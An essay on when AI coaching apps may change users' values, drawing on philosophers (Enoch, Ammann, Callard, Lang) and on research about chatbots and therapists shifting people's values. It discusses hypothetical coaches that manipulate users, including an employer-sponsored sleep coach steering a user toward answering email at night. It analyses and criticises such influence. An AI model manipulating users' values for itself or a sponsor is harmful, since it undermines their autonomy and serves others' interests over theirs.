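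Enoch thinks this holds even when a cafeteria sign announces the nudge, though the loss is then smaller. The more of a person's choice the nudge explains, the greater the loss. He imagines an employer who gives his staff sound reasons to save for retirement, but in a deep voice because he believes people trust deep voices. Their choice is partly their own and partly the result of the voice. Merely telling the man that a dish contains bacon is different, because he uses the information in his reasoning and the way it was delivered doesn't explain what he did.

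The parts of autonomy support differ in this respect. Giving Maya a true reason to run is like giving the information about the dish. A soothing tone is more like the deep voice, if the coach adopted it to win her over. In that case, the more the tone influenced her, the more autonomy she loses. In the pandemic experiment, wording made very little difference to people's motivation, so a single gentle message probably hardly reduces her autonomy. A coach that learned over months which tone worked on her in particular could reduce it more.

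This does not show that autonomy support is wrong. Enoch says that nudging can upset autonomy without wronging anyone, and he accepts that something similar happens when a lecturer is amusing so that students will pay attention. In his view, a nudge is wrong when the relationship includes a duty not to influence the person in that way, at least if nothing outweighs that duty. People don't owe it to everyone to leave their autonomy completely undisturbed. But Maya's coach has invited her to confide in it and knows when she is tired, so it plausibly owes her more than a cafeteria does.

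Using autonomy support because it works isn't necessarily manipulation. The coach's aim matters more. If the aim is for Maya to make a well-informed decision, her refusal after hearing the reasons is a good outcome, and the coach has no cause to try again with a more sympathetic opening. But if the aim is to get her to agree, her refusal is a failure, and the same sympathetic language becomes a sales technique. An outsider could look for the difference by asking the coach for the best reasons *not* to take up running and by checking how it treats users who say no.

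## What makes a change in someone's values legitimate

Accounts of manipulation focus on what the influencer does. One can also start with the person whose values are changing and ask how much she directs the change herself.

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), one of a series of posts, argues that human values are malleable. People care about different things at fifteen and at fifty, they are often unsure what they value, and some try to come to value things they don't yet appreciate. Ammann also argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both kinds. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes that designers must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and obstructing legitimate ones.

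One reader of the posts denied that people's deepest values change, or at least that people should want them to. On this view, if Maya comes to love running, she has only found a new way to serve something she valued all along, such as feeling well. We can always suppose such a deeper value exists, so the view is hard to refute and not very useful. The reader also admitted that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed ultimate values.

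Some apparent changes in values are really changes in belief, which are easier to deal with. If Maya stops wanting a nightcap because she learns that it ruins her sleep, a coach can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach doesn't help with genuine value change, in which even a person's fully informed preferences change over time.

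### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring and falls asleep when a friend who adores it takes him to a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it as his friend does. Elsa doesn't care for jazz either, but she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, to make its members love jazz, and she comes to love it too.

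Loving jazz is harmless, so if something is wrong with Elsa's change, it must be how the change came about. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. Someone who thinks a government's tax policy is terrible can still accept that the government won a fair election. Ammann also looks at procedure because a change in values changes the standard for judging the result. Daniel would now call his evenings at concerts well spent, but before the change he would have called them a waste.

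Ammann's criterion is how far the person determines the process, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, one based on a value he could only partly understand yet. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away her control of the process. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she offers the criterion as a starting point that she still wants to test on parenting and education.

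Daniel's interest in jazz probably came partly from his friend, so the criterion doesn't rule out goals that someone else introduces. An AI coach could likewise mention running to Maya, explain why people like it, and let her find out whether she does too.

Ammann's third case is closer to most coaching. A video site's recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no prior inkling that jazz was worth the trouble, and the company chose its algorithm mainly to make money. But nobody drugged Finley, who could presumably have closed the app. Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Maya is somewhat better off than Finley because she can argue with her coach, but she signed up for help with sleep and had no such inkling about running or her inbox.

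Being able to stop a change protects someone less if the change removes their wish to stop it. Throughout case B, Maya could tell the coach not to bring up her inbox again. But if the first two weeks teach her to enjoy the topic, she will never do so. Christman's condition addresses part of this problem because it depends on whether she would have resisted if she had paid attention to how she was coming to want this. Ammann's criterion seems to need a similar requirement, that Maya knows a change is under way and has a real chance to stop it early, while she still holds the values it might replace.

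*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, draws a line like Ammann's. Its rules for deciding when a conversation has distorted a user's value judgements exempt genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values, even if she has changed her mind. They also exempt a user who regrets what she did but not the values she acted on. These rules are sensible for sorting transcripts, but they rely partly on how the user feels about the outcome. Elsa feels fine about hers, so whether the rules exempt her depends on whether she was thoughtful, which is hard to tell from a transcript.

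In 2023, Ammann had to argue mostly by extrapolation that AI systems could change people's values, but there is now some direct evidence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), some people talked with a chatbot that tried to make their moral judgements stricter, and others with one that tried to make them more lenient. At three points in time, both groups and a control group rated how immoral the conduct was and how much punishment it deserved. The paper reports that the chatbot moved people's values in the intended direction and that the change persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards personal focus after people interact with language models. These results make the worry harder to dismiss as speculation, but neither shows that a coach can bring someone to internalize a goal, since judging an act more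 harshly is very different from taking up a goal such as running every morning.

### The coach that never suggests anything

Ammann describes two risks, that AI systems will cause illegitimate changes in people's values and that they will block legitimate ones. A cautious company that never let its coach raise a new goal would avoid the first risk but could run into the second. Ammann imagines a society that systematically stops people from taking up pursuits that might change them, and most of us would call it authoritarian. She also adapts an argument of John Stuart Mill's. People have often been wrong about what is worthwhile, so they have good reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

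A coach that doesn't mention running isn't preventing Maya from changing, because she can still hear about running from her sister. Declining to help someone change is usually quite different from preventing it, and a company is presumably allowed to sell a coach that only helps with sleep.

Ammann's more interesting argument is about *value collapse*, an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. What people value directs their attention. Once they express a value as a number, their attention narrows to what the number captures, and they miss the experiences that might have shown them it was incomplete. Her example is the grade average, which can draw students' attention away from curiosity and wisdom.

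Suppose Maya's coach works only on the goal she brought and gives her a sleep score every morning. An evening with friends lowers her score by eight points. After a few months she goes out less, though she never decided that sleep mattered more than her friends. Her values have become narrower even though the coach introduced no goal. Ammann expects more powerful systems to worsen this, because they are better at pursuing whatever someone has written down. She also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant considers only the tastes he already has, he is unlikely to come across anything that would change them.

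Nobody seems to know how often this happens to people with coaches, and Ammann claims only that numbers tend to have this effect. But refusing to ever mention a new goal is clearly not neutral. A coach has some reason to ask Maya now and then whether she still wants to work on sleep, and to mention other things she might care about, such as running, but this gives it no reason to keep pressing after she says no.

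### Don't people pick up values all the time?

One reader thought that Ammann made too much of changes in values. People who join a group pick up its values, at first as a sort of mask. The mask is hard to keep up under scrutiny, so they end up holding the values sincerely, and the reader saw nothing wrong with this. (The same reader disliked the example of Elsa, since cults are apparently bad at keeping their members.)

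Another reader was much gloomier about the same fact, pointing out that powerful people have often shaped what others value for their own ends, as when leaders whip up jingoism. This reader suspected that employers had instilled much of the value people place on professional success. Ammann agreed, and added that we have to judge changes in values using our own values, which history has already shaped.

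The first reader is surely right that absorbing values from a group is normal and often harmless. Ammann's criterion would be wrong if it ruled out all such influence, but it needn't, because groups differ in how far their members can argue, hold back or leave. Members can also change the group. If Maya stops replying at night, a few colleagues may do the same, and the office norm weakens a little. Her coach's instructions stay the same however she behaves, unless the company rewrites them. So even if she might have picked up the habit of replying at night from her colleagues anyway, that doesn't show that her employer may use a coach to teach it to her.

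Another objection is that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't correct its course. The reader who raised it compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If the person would approve of the change both now and with much more knowledge and reflection, perhaps it doesn't matter that they couldn't turn back. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument, but she doubted that there is a single answer to what a person's wiser self would approve of, or that anyone could discover it. She also conceded that her view rules out pressing a button that would magically make everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow gave each person a say.

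That is a serious drawback of the button, but coaches rarely face anything like it. Maya can stop running for two weeks without losing much, so a coach has little excuse for making a change hard to interrupt.

### Asking Maya how she wants to be changed

If the process matters, a coach could ask the user which processes she accepts. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two relevant kinds of preference. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences to have, and a *preference-change preference* is about how preferences are formed. Maya might wish she loved running but not want anyone to shame her into it. She might also welcome arguments about anything, including her inbox, but not want to become someone who cares about email at midnight. A coach that knew only one of these kinds of preference could lead her to values she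 doesn't want or change her values in ways she objects to.

Franklin and colleagues draw on published guidance about nudging to argue that people have strong reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative and that serve their own goals. That may be so, but people don't always prefer what they have reason to prefer, and some like a coach who acts like a drill sergeant.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that a system should ask for a person's consent before showing her something likely to change her preferences. This would require the system to predict the change, which a coach can't reliably do. The paper's comparison with film ratings suggests an easier version, because a rating warns a viewer what is in a film without predicting how it will affect her. A coach could tell Maya that it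 would like to spend a few weeks making the case for running, using reasons and reminders. It could add that some people end up caring about running for its own sake. Maya could then agree to hear the reasons but decline the reminders.

Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a system should show the user what it has inferred about her preferences, with examples from her history, so that she can correct it. Maya's coach might tell her that she has brought up unread messages on nine of the last ten evenings and ask whether she wants them to matter this much. The question would be useful in case B, but an employer that wanted the messages answered might not want the coach to ask it.

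Answers to such questions may be fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 people about 22 months after they had described how an AI model should behave. When shown their old answers, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. This probably overstates the stability, because people may be inclined to agree with something they once wrote. The question was also about how an AI should behave in general, not how it might change what they want. But the procedure would suit a coach well, since it could show Maya her earlier answer from time to time and let her edit it until it was right.

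But a coach can influence these preferences too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her apparent approval, though they don't know how easy this would be. A coach could talk for a month about how growth requires discomfort and then ask Maya whether she minds being pushed. Even an honest question has some effect, since people's stated preferences depend on how questions are worded and ordered.

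The obvious precaution is to ask users how they want to change before the coaching starts, ideally through someone with no stake in the answer, and to keep a record. But if the coach treats Maya's first answers as binding, she can't change her mind, which is a version of Ammann's second risk. It seems better to let her revise her answers, but to be suspicious if revisions tend to go in one direction. If users who at first refuse pressure often come to accept it after a few months with the same coach, the company should find out why before it relies on their consent.

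### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change a person, regardless of what she says about the change. It compares how her preferences develop over time with the coach to how they would develop under some baseline, such as having no coach.

Let θₜ stand for Maya's preferences at time *t*, π for the coach's way of behaving (its *policy*) and π₀ for the baseline policy. The gap between the two paths at time *t* is

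Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where *E* means the expected, or average, state of her preferences and *d* is some measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran then set two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ for every t

The first limits the sum of the gaps over the whole period to a total budget *B*. The second limits the gap at any single step to δₘₐₓ.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but their formula controls distance from the baseline. Suppose Maya's enthusiasm for running would stay at a baseline of 2 out of 10 without the coach, but with the coach it rises by a point a week to 6 and stays there. Her weekly gaps from the baseline are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and so on. If δₘₐₓ is 1.5, the coach breaks the limit in week 2, although Maya never moves by more than a point a week. To control speed, the formula would have to compare each week's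 gap with the previous week's.

The total limit also counts a lasting change more heavily than a passing one of the same size. The gaps add up to 10 by week 4, and the total grows by 4 every week after that, so the coach exceeds a limit of 30 in week 10 even if it hasn't mentioned running since week 4. This may be reasonable for a safeguard, but it would weigh heavily against any goal that a person had fully internalized. The formula can also miss large effects because it compares averages. If the coach is equally likely to raise Maya's interest in late replies by three points or to lower it by three, the average gap is zero.

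These problems look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a sketch. Choosing the baseline and the distance measure is harder, and they deliberately leave both open, along with the sizes of the limits. They say the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development, and that in education it might be a human tutor. They don't say who should make these choices. Unless a regulator or the user has a say, the company that builds the coach or the sponsor that buys it will make them in practice.

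That gives the company or sponsor a good deal of power. Maya's new interest in late replies counts as a large change if the baseline is Maya without a coach, but it may count as almost none if the baseline is a typical employee at her firm, where everybody replies at night. The distance measure matters just as much, because a developer who gives a low weight to time with one's children can record a big loss there as a small change. Nobody can observe how Maya would have changed without a coach. A company could compare users with similar people still on a waiting list, but that would give it an average for the group, not her own path.

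### Can the amount stand in for the kind?

A limit on influence is attractive because it doesn't depend on whether Maya is glad afterwards, so a coach can't meet it by making her grateful. It also covers the combined effect of small influences, such as forty slightly warmer replies, none of which would look worrying alone. A proper limit on speed would give her time to notice what was happening and object, which is part of what Ammann wants.

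But case A and case B could involve changes of the same size. A coach could stay within a small budget for change while using only guilt. Honest information can also change what someone wants overnight, as when Maya learns she has a heart condition and shouldn't run. Under a strict limit on speed, telling her plainly would count against the coach. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that comparison with no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing path is harmful, and they mention addiction. Someone coming off heroin may need large changes quickly.

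Ashton and Franklin criticize an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues on much the same grounds. The proposal penalized a recommender for moving users away from the preferences they would have developed if it had shown them items at random. Measuring what the system caused can't separate users who welcome the change from those who would object to it, so someone has to ask them.

Besides the budget, Kanwal and Tran set four other constraints. They call these meta-preferences too, although they are rules for the system and needn't be anything Maya has said she wants. The coach must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, must limit conflict among her preferences, and must leave her reasonably satisfied when she looks back at the end. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open. The constraint on beliefs would rule out lying to her about running. But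 her satisfaction at the end is judged by her final preferences, which the coach may have shaped. Keeping her options open comes closest to Ammann's criterion because it protects her ability to change course, but it applies mainly when the system is uncertain. If the coach became confident that Maya loved late replies, it would have less reason to hold back, even if it had caused her to love them.

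A limit on how much users' values change could help decide when someone should judge what kind of change it is, but it can't replace that judgement. If users of a sleep coach start to care much more about their inboxes than similar people on the waiting list do, someone outside the company could, with the users' permission, read a sample of their conversations and ask them whether they had wanted this change.

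## Users who ask to be changed

Sometimes the user asks for the change. Suppose Omar opens a coaching app and types, "Make me someone who cares about fitness." He already believes that exercise is good, but he has never minded missing it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adapts Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something takes more than believing it is good. A person who values fitness also has feelings about it, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards these responses as appropriate. On this account, Omar is asking the app to help him develop the parts of valuing fitness that go beyond belief.

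Omar has very clearly invited the coach to change him. It is less clear exactly what that invitation covers and whether it still applies in May.

### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Omar might have a practical purpose. Perhaps his blood pressure is high and he thinks he would exercise more if he cared about exercise. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*, and her examples include joining a gym for one's health and jogging to have more energy. A self-cultivator can see in advance what the change is for, because she already holds the value it serves.

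But perhaps Omar's blood pressure is fine. He has watched his sister come home delighted from a long run in the rain, and he suspects he is missing something. He wants to see in running what she sees in it. Callard calls this *aspiration*, which means working towards a value one doesn't yet fully grasp.

Omar's reason to start running can't fully be the pleasure his sister takes in it, since he doesn't yet understand that pleasure. He needs a proleptic reason, like Daniel's for going to jazz concerts. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard writes that such a reason has a near face, which appeals to the person he is now, and a far face, which only the person he becomes can fully see. Omar might go out on Saturday because he promised to meet his sister. He knows that this isn't what makes running worthwhile, but going gets him closer to finding out what does. Callard's own example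 is someone who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. Needing to do so is a sign that she doesn't appreciate the music, and the pinching makes sense only as a step towards listening without it.

Callard has to explain how this differs both from satisfying a desire Omar already has and from being changed by something outside him. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Omar's love of running follows from his old values, he has only worked out their consequences. If it doesn't, it seems to be an accident or somebody else's doing. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Omar tries to live up to a person he only partly understands, rather than designing that person to suit his January values. The value is therefore new, but he takes each step towards it for what he sees as a reason.

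One could object that Omar must already like the idea of running a little, and that he is just satisfying this weak desire. Callard replies that the aspirant's early appreciation is only unsteady, temporary support while she reaches for something firmer. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book, criticizes her account because its aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no actual desire for it. Most real users are probably motivated by a mixture of curiosity, vanity and worry about their health.

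The distinction is useful to a coach even if it is one of degree. A self-cultivator can check his own progress, for instance with a blood-pressure cuff, while an aspirant can't confidently judge how he is doing. The aspirant therefore relies on other people's assessments, which gives a coach unusual power over him.

It also limits what "make me" can mean. Omar can't leave the work to the coach, because the work consists of coming to see the value himself. A patient can leave her cure to a doctor because she knows she wants to be well and needn't learn medicine. Callard compares good help to steadying a child learning to ride a bicycle and gradually reducing the support. If Omar needs the coach as much in December as he did in January, something has probably gone wrong, even if he runs every day.

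### A bad month of May

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, applies Callard's ideas to AI. He imagines a personalized adviser that keeps one model of the user as he is and another of the person he wants to be, and gives the advice most likely to bring the two together. But people change their minds about who they want to be. Lang calls the resulting difficulty the *Anchoring Problem*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, in which case it will miss real changes. Or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever he now aspires to, in which case it will go along with his excuses. (A developer who scores the coach has to make a similar choice between a user's earlier and later values.)

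Suppose Omar runs three times a week until the end of April, then only twice in all of May. When the coach asks about it, he types, "Honestly, I don't think I care about this."

Lang would consider three explanations. The coach may have misunderstood Omar from the start, and recorded that he wanted to be a runner when he would have been just as happy dancing. Omar may have changed his mind after giving running a fair try and finding it dull. Or he may be showing weakness of will (*akrasia*). In that case he still thinks he ought to run, but finds it easier to disown the goal than to keep failing at it.

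Omar's wording gives the coach some evidence. "I never wanted this" suggests a misunderstanding and "I don't want this any more" suggests a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either. Lang therefore also considers feelings. If Omar feels he has betrayed himself, that is some evidence of akrasia, whereas if his January ambition now seems foreign to him, he has more likely changed his mind. Lang would also be suspicious if Omar moved from "I find this unbearably hard" to "this asks too much", because worthwhile aspirations often feel unbearable at the time. If Omar's new shift starts at six in the morning, he may value running as much as ever but no longer have time for it.

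Guilt is a worse guide than Lang suggests, because people also feel it about goals they have only introjected. Omar's guilt could mean that he still values running, or that he never did and merely absorbed a demand. A coach that shamed him in March could even take his remaining shame in May as proof that he cares. Lang accepts that the signs are fallible, and mentions Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery but is right to help him.

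The coach might do better to change the circumstances and see how Omar responds, for example by suggesting that he run at lunchtime instead of at dawn, or take a month off with nobody counting. If he is eager to try the lunchtime run, he was probably sick of the alarm clock and not of running.

### Reasoning it out together

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together, which he calls *co-reasoning*. The coach contributes its memory and its ability to spot patterns, and Omar contributes what he knows about his life and feelings. If the coach doubts that Omar has changed his mind, it has to explain why, and Omar has to explain what changed. He only has to defend the claim that he holds his new values, not the values themselves. The more sudden, large and unexplained the change, the more explanation the coach may ask for. If they can't settle the matter, the coach leaves its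 models as they are and waits for more evidence.

Such a system needs a theory of how values change and a way to tell a real change from a lapse. Lang also thinks it must be able to argue competently in every area of philosophy. The reasons it gives Omar must also be the ones that actually produced its doubt, which is difficult because a language model's explanation can differ sharply from the process behind its answer. Lang points to new tools for inspecting models' internals. A simpler coach could at least show Omar which entries in his log prompted the question.

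The arrangement is also demanding for Omar. Lang says the adviser never vetoes or coerces, and only refuses to revise its picture of the user without support. But people don't have to justify quitting a gym. It helps to separate the coach's conclusions from its actions. It can keep predicting that Omar will want to run again, but it should stop the reminders if he tells it to. If he was only making an excuse, he loses a few weeks of running and can ask for help again in June, whereas if he had changed his mind and the coach kept going, it would spend those weeks pushing a goal he no longer has.

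Lang answers the objection that an adviser that helps people live by their own values might help an aspiring eugenicist. He replies that companies can exclude the most repugnant values, and that bad values should tend not to survive so much self-examination. The second reply seems optimistic, since people can also reason their way further into a bad idea. Another worry is that the adviser will shape the values it is supposed to track. If it tells Omar that he is naturally competitive, he may believe it and become so. Lang answers that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that the adviser can stick to plain factual statements unless the user chooses otherwise. He also rejects the charge that such advisers would isolate people with their own opinions, because many would send them out into the world. An adviser would hardly tell someone who aspires to be a better father to see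 less of his family, for example.

Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, opposes personalization on the ground that truths about what matters don't form a neat system. If so, a model can't simply extrapolate from Omar's past values to what he should care about next. Lang agrees that an adviser mustn't decide for the user, and thinks the user still decides when the two reason together. In the bad month of May, there may also be no fact yet about whether Omar still values running, because he has to settle it by deciding.

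Queloz's second criticism, in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), is about the adviser's power over Omar. When they disagree about what Omar really values, the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions when he felt differently, which he will find hard to resist. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, just as Omar should take thirty friends and relatives seriously if they all told him the same thing.

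The comparison with friends makes the adviser's evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty friends have partly independent views, while the 132 entries all come from one system that may have influenced what Omar felt each time. The entries also show only that he used to care, which he may not be denying.

Queloz also worries that bad actors will use advisers to manipulate people. Lang replies that a properly personalized adviser takes in information from its user alone, so third parties could influence it only through basic assumptions, such as its theory of how values change. He suggests that some of these assumptions may need to be disclosed, and concedes that making companies comply is a separate matter. A coach that takes instructions from an employer does not fit his design.

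### What the request covers

Omar named a target, which Callard thinks aspirants usually need, because a person who turns from classics to romance to music is drifting. The request "Make me a better person" would leave a coach free to pursue almost anything. L. A. Paul has suggested people might rationally choose a life-changing experience because they want to have new preferences. Callard objects that the same reason would support both having a child and emigrating. Ticking a box marked "I'm open to change" has much the same problem, since it supports every goal equally.

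Undergraduates are an exception. Many arrive at university with no idea what they will come to care about, and Callard came to classics through physics. She thinks this can work because universities are unusual. They offer a huge range of subjects, and professors guide students into a subject only if the students devote themselves to it. Students also have time to explore without producing anything of value to anyone else. A coach could offer the same range of subjects, but an employer who pays for the coach may well want something of value in return.

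Omar can consent to the coach trying to make him care about fitness before he knows what that is like, as long as he understands the process. If consent required a full grasp of the result, nobody could agree to become a parent. Neither Omar nor the coach can fully describe the outcome, but the coach can tell him what it will do and how often, what data it will use, who is paying, and how to make it stop.

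Lang admits that personalization makes it hard to predict how one user's adviser will behave and what influence it will have. He adds that advertisers, campaigns and friends already nudge people constantly. That is true, but most of them never asked for consent, so they set a low standard. If the coach can't say in January how it will try to persuade Omar in April, it should ask for his consent again in April.

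Asking again also suits the way people aspire. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason stresses that the moment of saying "let's go for it" is only one part of a longer transformation. By April, Omar knows more about running than he did in January, including how much time it takes, and he may have begun to see why people like it. His consent is then better informed, although the coach has had longer to influence it.

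Broad consent at sign-up is weak because the user gives it when he knows least, and the company may rely on it for years. Suppose Omar agrees in January that the coach "may suggest new goals". In March it suggests strength training, in May a strict diet, and in July giving up Friday drinks with his friends. Each goal is a short step from the one before, but in January he may never have imagined that caring about fitness would mean giving up those Fridays. The coach should compare each new goal with his original request as well as with the previous goal. Permission to suggest a goal also doesn't include permission to spend weeks persuading him to adopt it.

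### May January bind May?

Omar might foresee his bad month and add to his request, "Don't let me quit, whatever I say."

Callard accepts that some resolutions bind a person's later self, and uses Richard Holton's work to explain why. Someone who decides after careful thought to give up smoking can expect cravings to distort his judgement. When a craving comes, he has reason to stick to the decision without reconsidering it, because he made it when his judgement was clearer. If Omar runs to lower his blood pressure, the same reasoning applies when he is tempted to skip a run on a wet morning.

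It doesn't carry over to new values, where the earlier self is in no better position to judge. Callard calls that self "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". By May, Omar has run about fifty times. If he has given running real attention and found nothing to value in it, he knows something he didn't know in January, and it would be odd to hold him to his earlier, less informed view.

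But aspirants also have days when their motivation dips, and Callard describes them steeling themselves against television and naps. A short delay seems a reasonable compromise. Omar could agree in January that if he wants to quit, the coach will ask him once more on Sunday and drop the subject if he hasn't changed his mind. This protects him against a passing mood without letting a decision he made in January bind him all summer.

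"Whatever I say" goes too far. Lang argues that users cannot coherently use personalization to submit to a dictatorial adviser that disregards their own perspective, and he compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. The delay also should not apply to the coach's methods. If Omar asked for a drill sergeant but finds the shouting humiliating, the coach should stop shouting at once.

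### What Maya asked for

A request made beforehand can license a coach to spend weeks trying to instil a goal that it introduced, provided that:

- the user made the request before the coach began steering him towards that goal;
- he could have recognized the goal as part of what he was asking for;
- he knew how the coach would go about it and who else stood to gain;
- the coach asks again when the goal turns out to cost more than he expected, or when it wants to use new methods;
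- he can call it off, after at most a short delay that he chose himself.

In case A, Maya asked only to sleep better. Her request covers running as a means to sleep, so the coach can show her the evidence and remind her to run if she wants reminders. It doesn't cover getting her to value running apart from its effect on her sleep. Case A therefore fails as it stands, which may surprise people who saw nothing wrong with it. The coach could easily fix this by asking her first, and may go ahead if she agrees and the other conditions hold. If she comes to love running without the coach trying to bring that about, the coach doesn't need permission.

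In case B, the user's request for better sleep counts against the new goal, because answering messages at night will probably make her sleep less. Agreeing to "new goals" at sign-up wouldn't change that, since someone who asks a coach for better sleep couldn't be expected to see midnight email as part of the request. Being glad of the habit afterwards wouldn't be enough either.

Maya could conceivably ask the coach to help her become someone who stays on top of her work, even in the evenings, knowing that her employer would like faster replies and that she is free to refuse. The coach could then help her, but it would first have to point out that she had also asked to be in bed by eleven, and let her choose between the two goals.

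## What therapists and human coaches are permitted to do

Therapists faced much the same question long before AI coaches existed. A client may come for help with insomnia or a failing marriage, and by the end of therapy some of what she cares about may have changed. Psychologists call it *value conversion* when a client's values move towards her therapist's. Barnett and Teehan (2022), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, note that it occurs even when the therapist isn't trying to change the client's values.

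### Do clients come to share their therapists' values?

In a classic study published in 1955, the psychologist David Rosenthal measured twelve patients' moral values on matters such as sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy, and compared them with their therapists' values. Only the patients who improved had moved closer to their therapists' values.

Twelve patients is very few, and the result depends on who decides that a patient has improved. Kelly and Strupp's 1992 study suggests that therapists may see more progress in patients who adopt their values. It used the Rokeach Value Survey, which covers 36 values such as wisdom, freedom and honesty. *The Role of Values and Personality in Therapeutic Alliance* reports that therapists saw more improvement in patients who took on more of their values, with a correlation of 0.45. Neither the patients' own ratings nor those of an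 independent clinician showed this link. The independent clinician saw the most improvement when patient and therapist had moderately similar values.

So therapists' ratings may account for the link between conversion and recovery, at least in this study. That undermines the idea that conversion is good for patients, but it leaves open whether patients' values change and whether the therapist causes the change.

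Some of the similarity between therapists' and clients' values probably arises because clients with different values drop out. *Client and Therapist Values in Relation to Drop-Out*, a study of 78 pairs, found that clients whose values differed from their therapist's were more likely to leave early. Those who remain can therefore seem to have adopted their therapist's values even if their own haven't changed.

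Rosenthal measured changes within individual patients, which drop-out can't explain but recovery might. Suppose a depressed man rates the importance of friendship at 2 out of 10 when he starts therapy, while his therapist and most other people rate it at 7. After he recovers, he rates it at 6. He has moved four points closer to his therapist's rating, but also to most other people's. To isolate the therapist's influence, researchers would have to check whether clients' values move further towards those of their own therapist than towards those of a therapist they never met. Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer made a similar comparison in 1967 and found that therapists' values were more like those of their own patients than those of randomly chosen ones, though that could also reflect how patients and therapists were paired or which patients stayed.

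Bondy (1969), in *Completed Psychotherapies*, examined whether the values therapists express in sessions influence their clients. He took twelve five-minute segments from recordings of each of 35 completed therapies and had raters score every therapist statement for two values, being responsible and being trustful. He found no detectable relation between how often therapists expressed these values and how much clients improved on a standard personality test. But he tested only two values and didn't measure whether clients adopted them.

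Clients' values probably move towards their therapists' sometimes. None of these designs shows how much of the movement the therapist causes, and a few decades of further research didn't clarify this much. *The Role of Values and Personality in Therapeutic Alliance* searched the literature from 1990 to 2015 and found only one study that directly measured values alongside the quality of the therapeutic relationship.

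### Influence that comes with the job

In a 1987 survey of 319 American psychotherapists, 89% said that a therapist's values directly influence therapy. Clients may be less aware of this influence, which would give them less reason to watch for it. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023) interviewed 15 expert therapists and 13 former clients in Chile, and nearly all of those who regarded therapy as free of values were clients.

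A recent preprint, *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion*, argues that trying to convert clients' values is integral to therapy. Its evidence is a close reading of the Gloria films, in which the therapists Carl Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls each hold a session with the same woman. Rogers is a good test because he was known for not telling clients what to do. Yet a therapist who keeps returning a client's questions to her is also teaching her to trust her own feelings over other people's rules. The preprint adds that there is less evidence that such attempts succeed. Three filmed sessions can show therapists pressing a value on a client, but they are poor evidence of what she believed a year later.

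If some influence is unavoidable, therapists need a way to tell which influence is proper. In a 1986 paper on value conversion, the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit argued, roughly, that therapists may influence values that bear on mental health but not moral, religious or political values. A therapist treating an anxious client may encourage her to value saying what she wants, since that is part of getting better, which he was hired and trained to help with. He should not try to persuade her to leave her church, because he was neither hired nor trained to do that.

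However, the border is blurred, because some people consider saying what one wants a health value and others consider it selfishness. Tjeltveit seems to accept this in his later work. In a review of his 1999 book *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, published under the same title, Schmidt-Felzmann (2001) reports his claim that no therapist can avoid acting as an ethicist. The distinction also allows coaches too much if it is the only test. Running is a health matter, so Maya's coach could instil a love of running, even though her request for help with sleep didn't cover it.

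Professional codes limit what therapists do with their values more than which values they may hold. Barnett and Teehan say that licensed therapists must put the client's interests first, and advise them to disclose possible conflicts of values early and to consult colleagues when their convictions start to affect their decisions. Therapists may offer treatment based on a particular religion if clients know this before they choose it. Imposing a value on a client who came for something else is less acceptable. Barnett and Teehan describe a student counsellor whose graduate programme dismissed her after she insisted on her right to tell gay clients that being gay is immoral.

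### Letting the client make the argument

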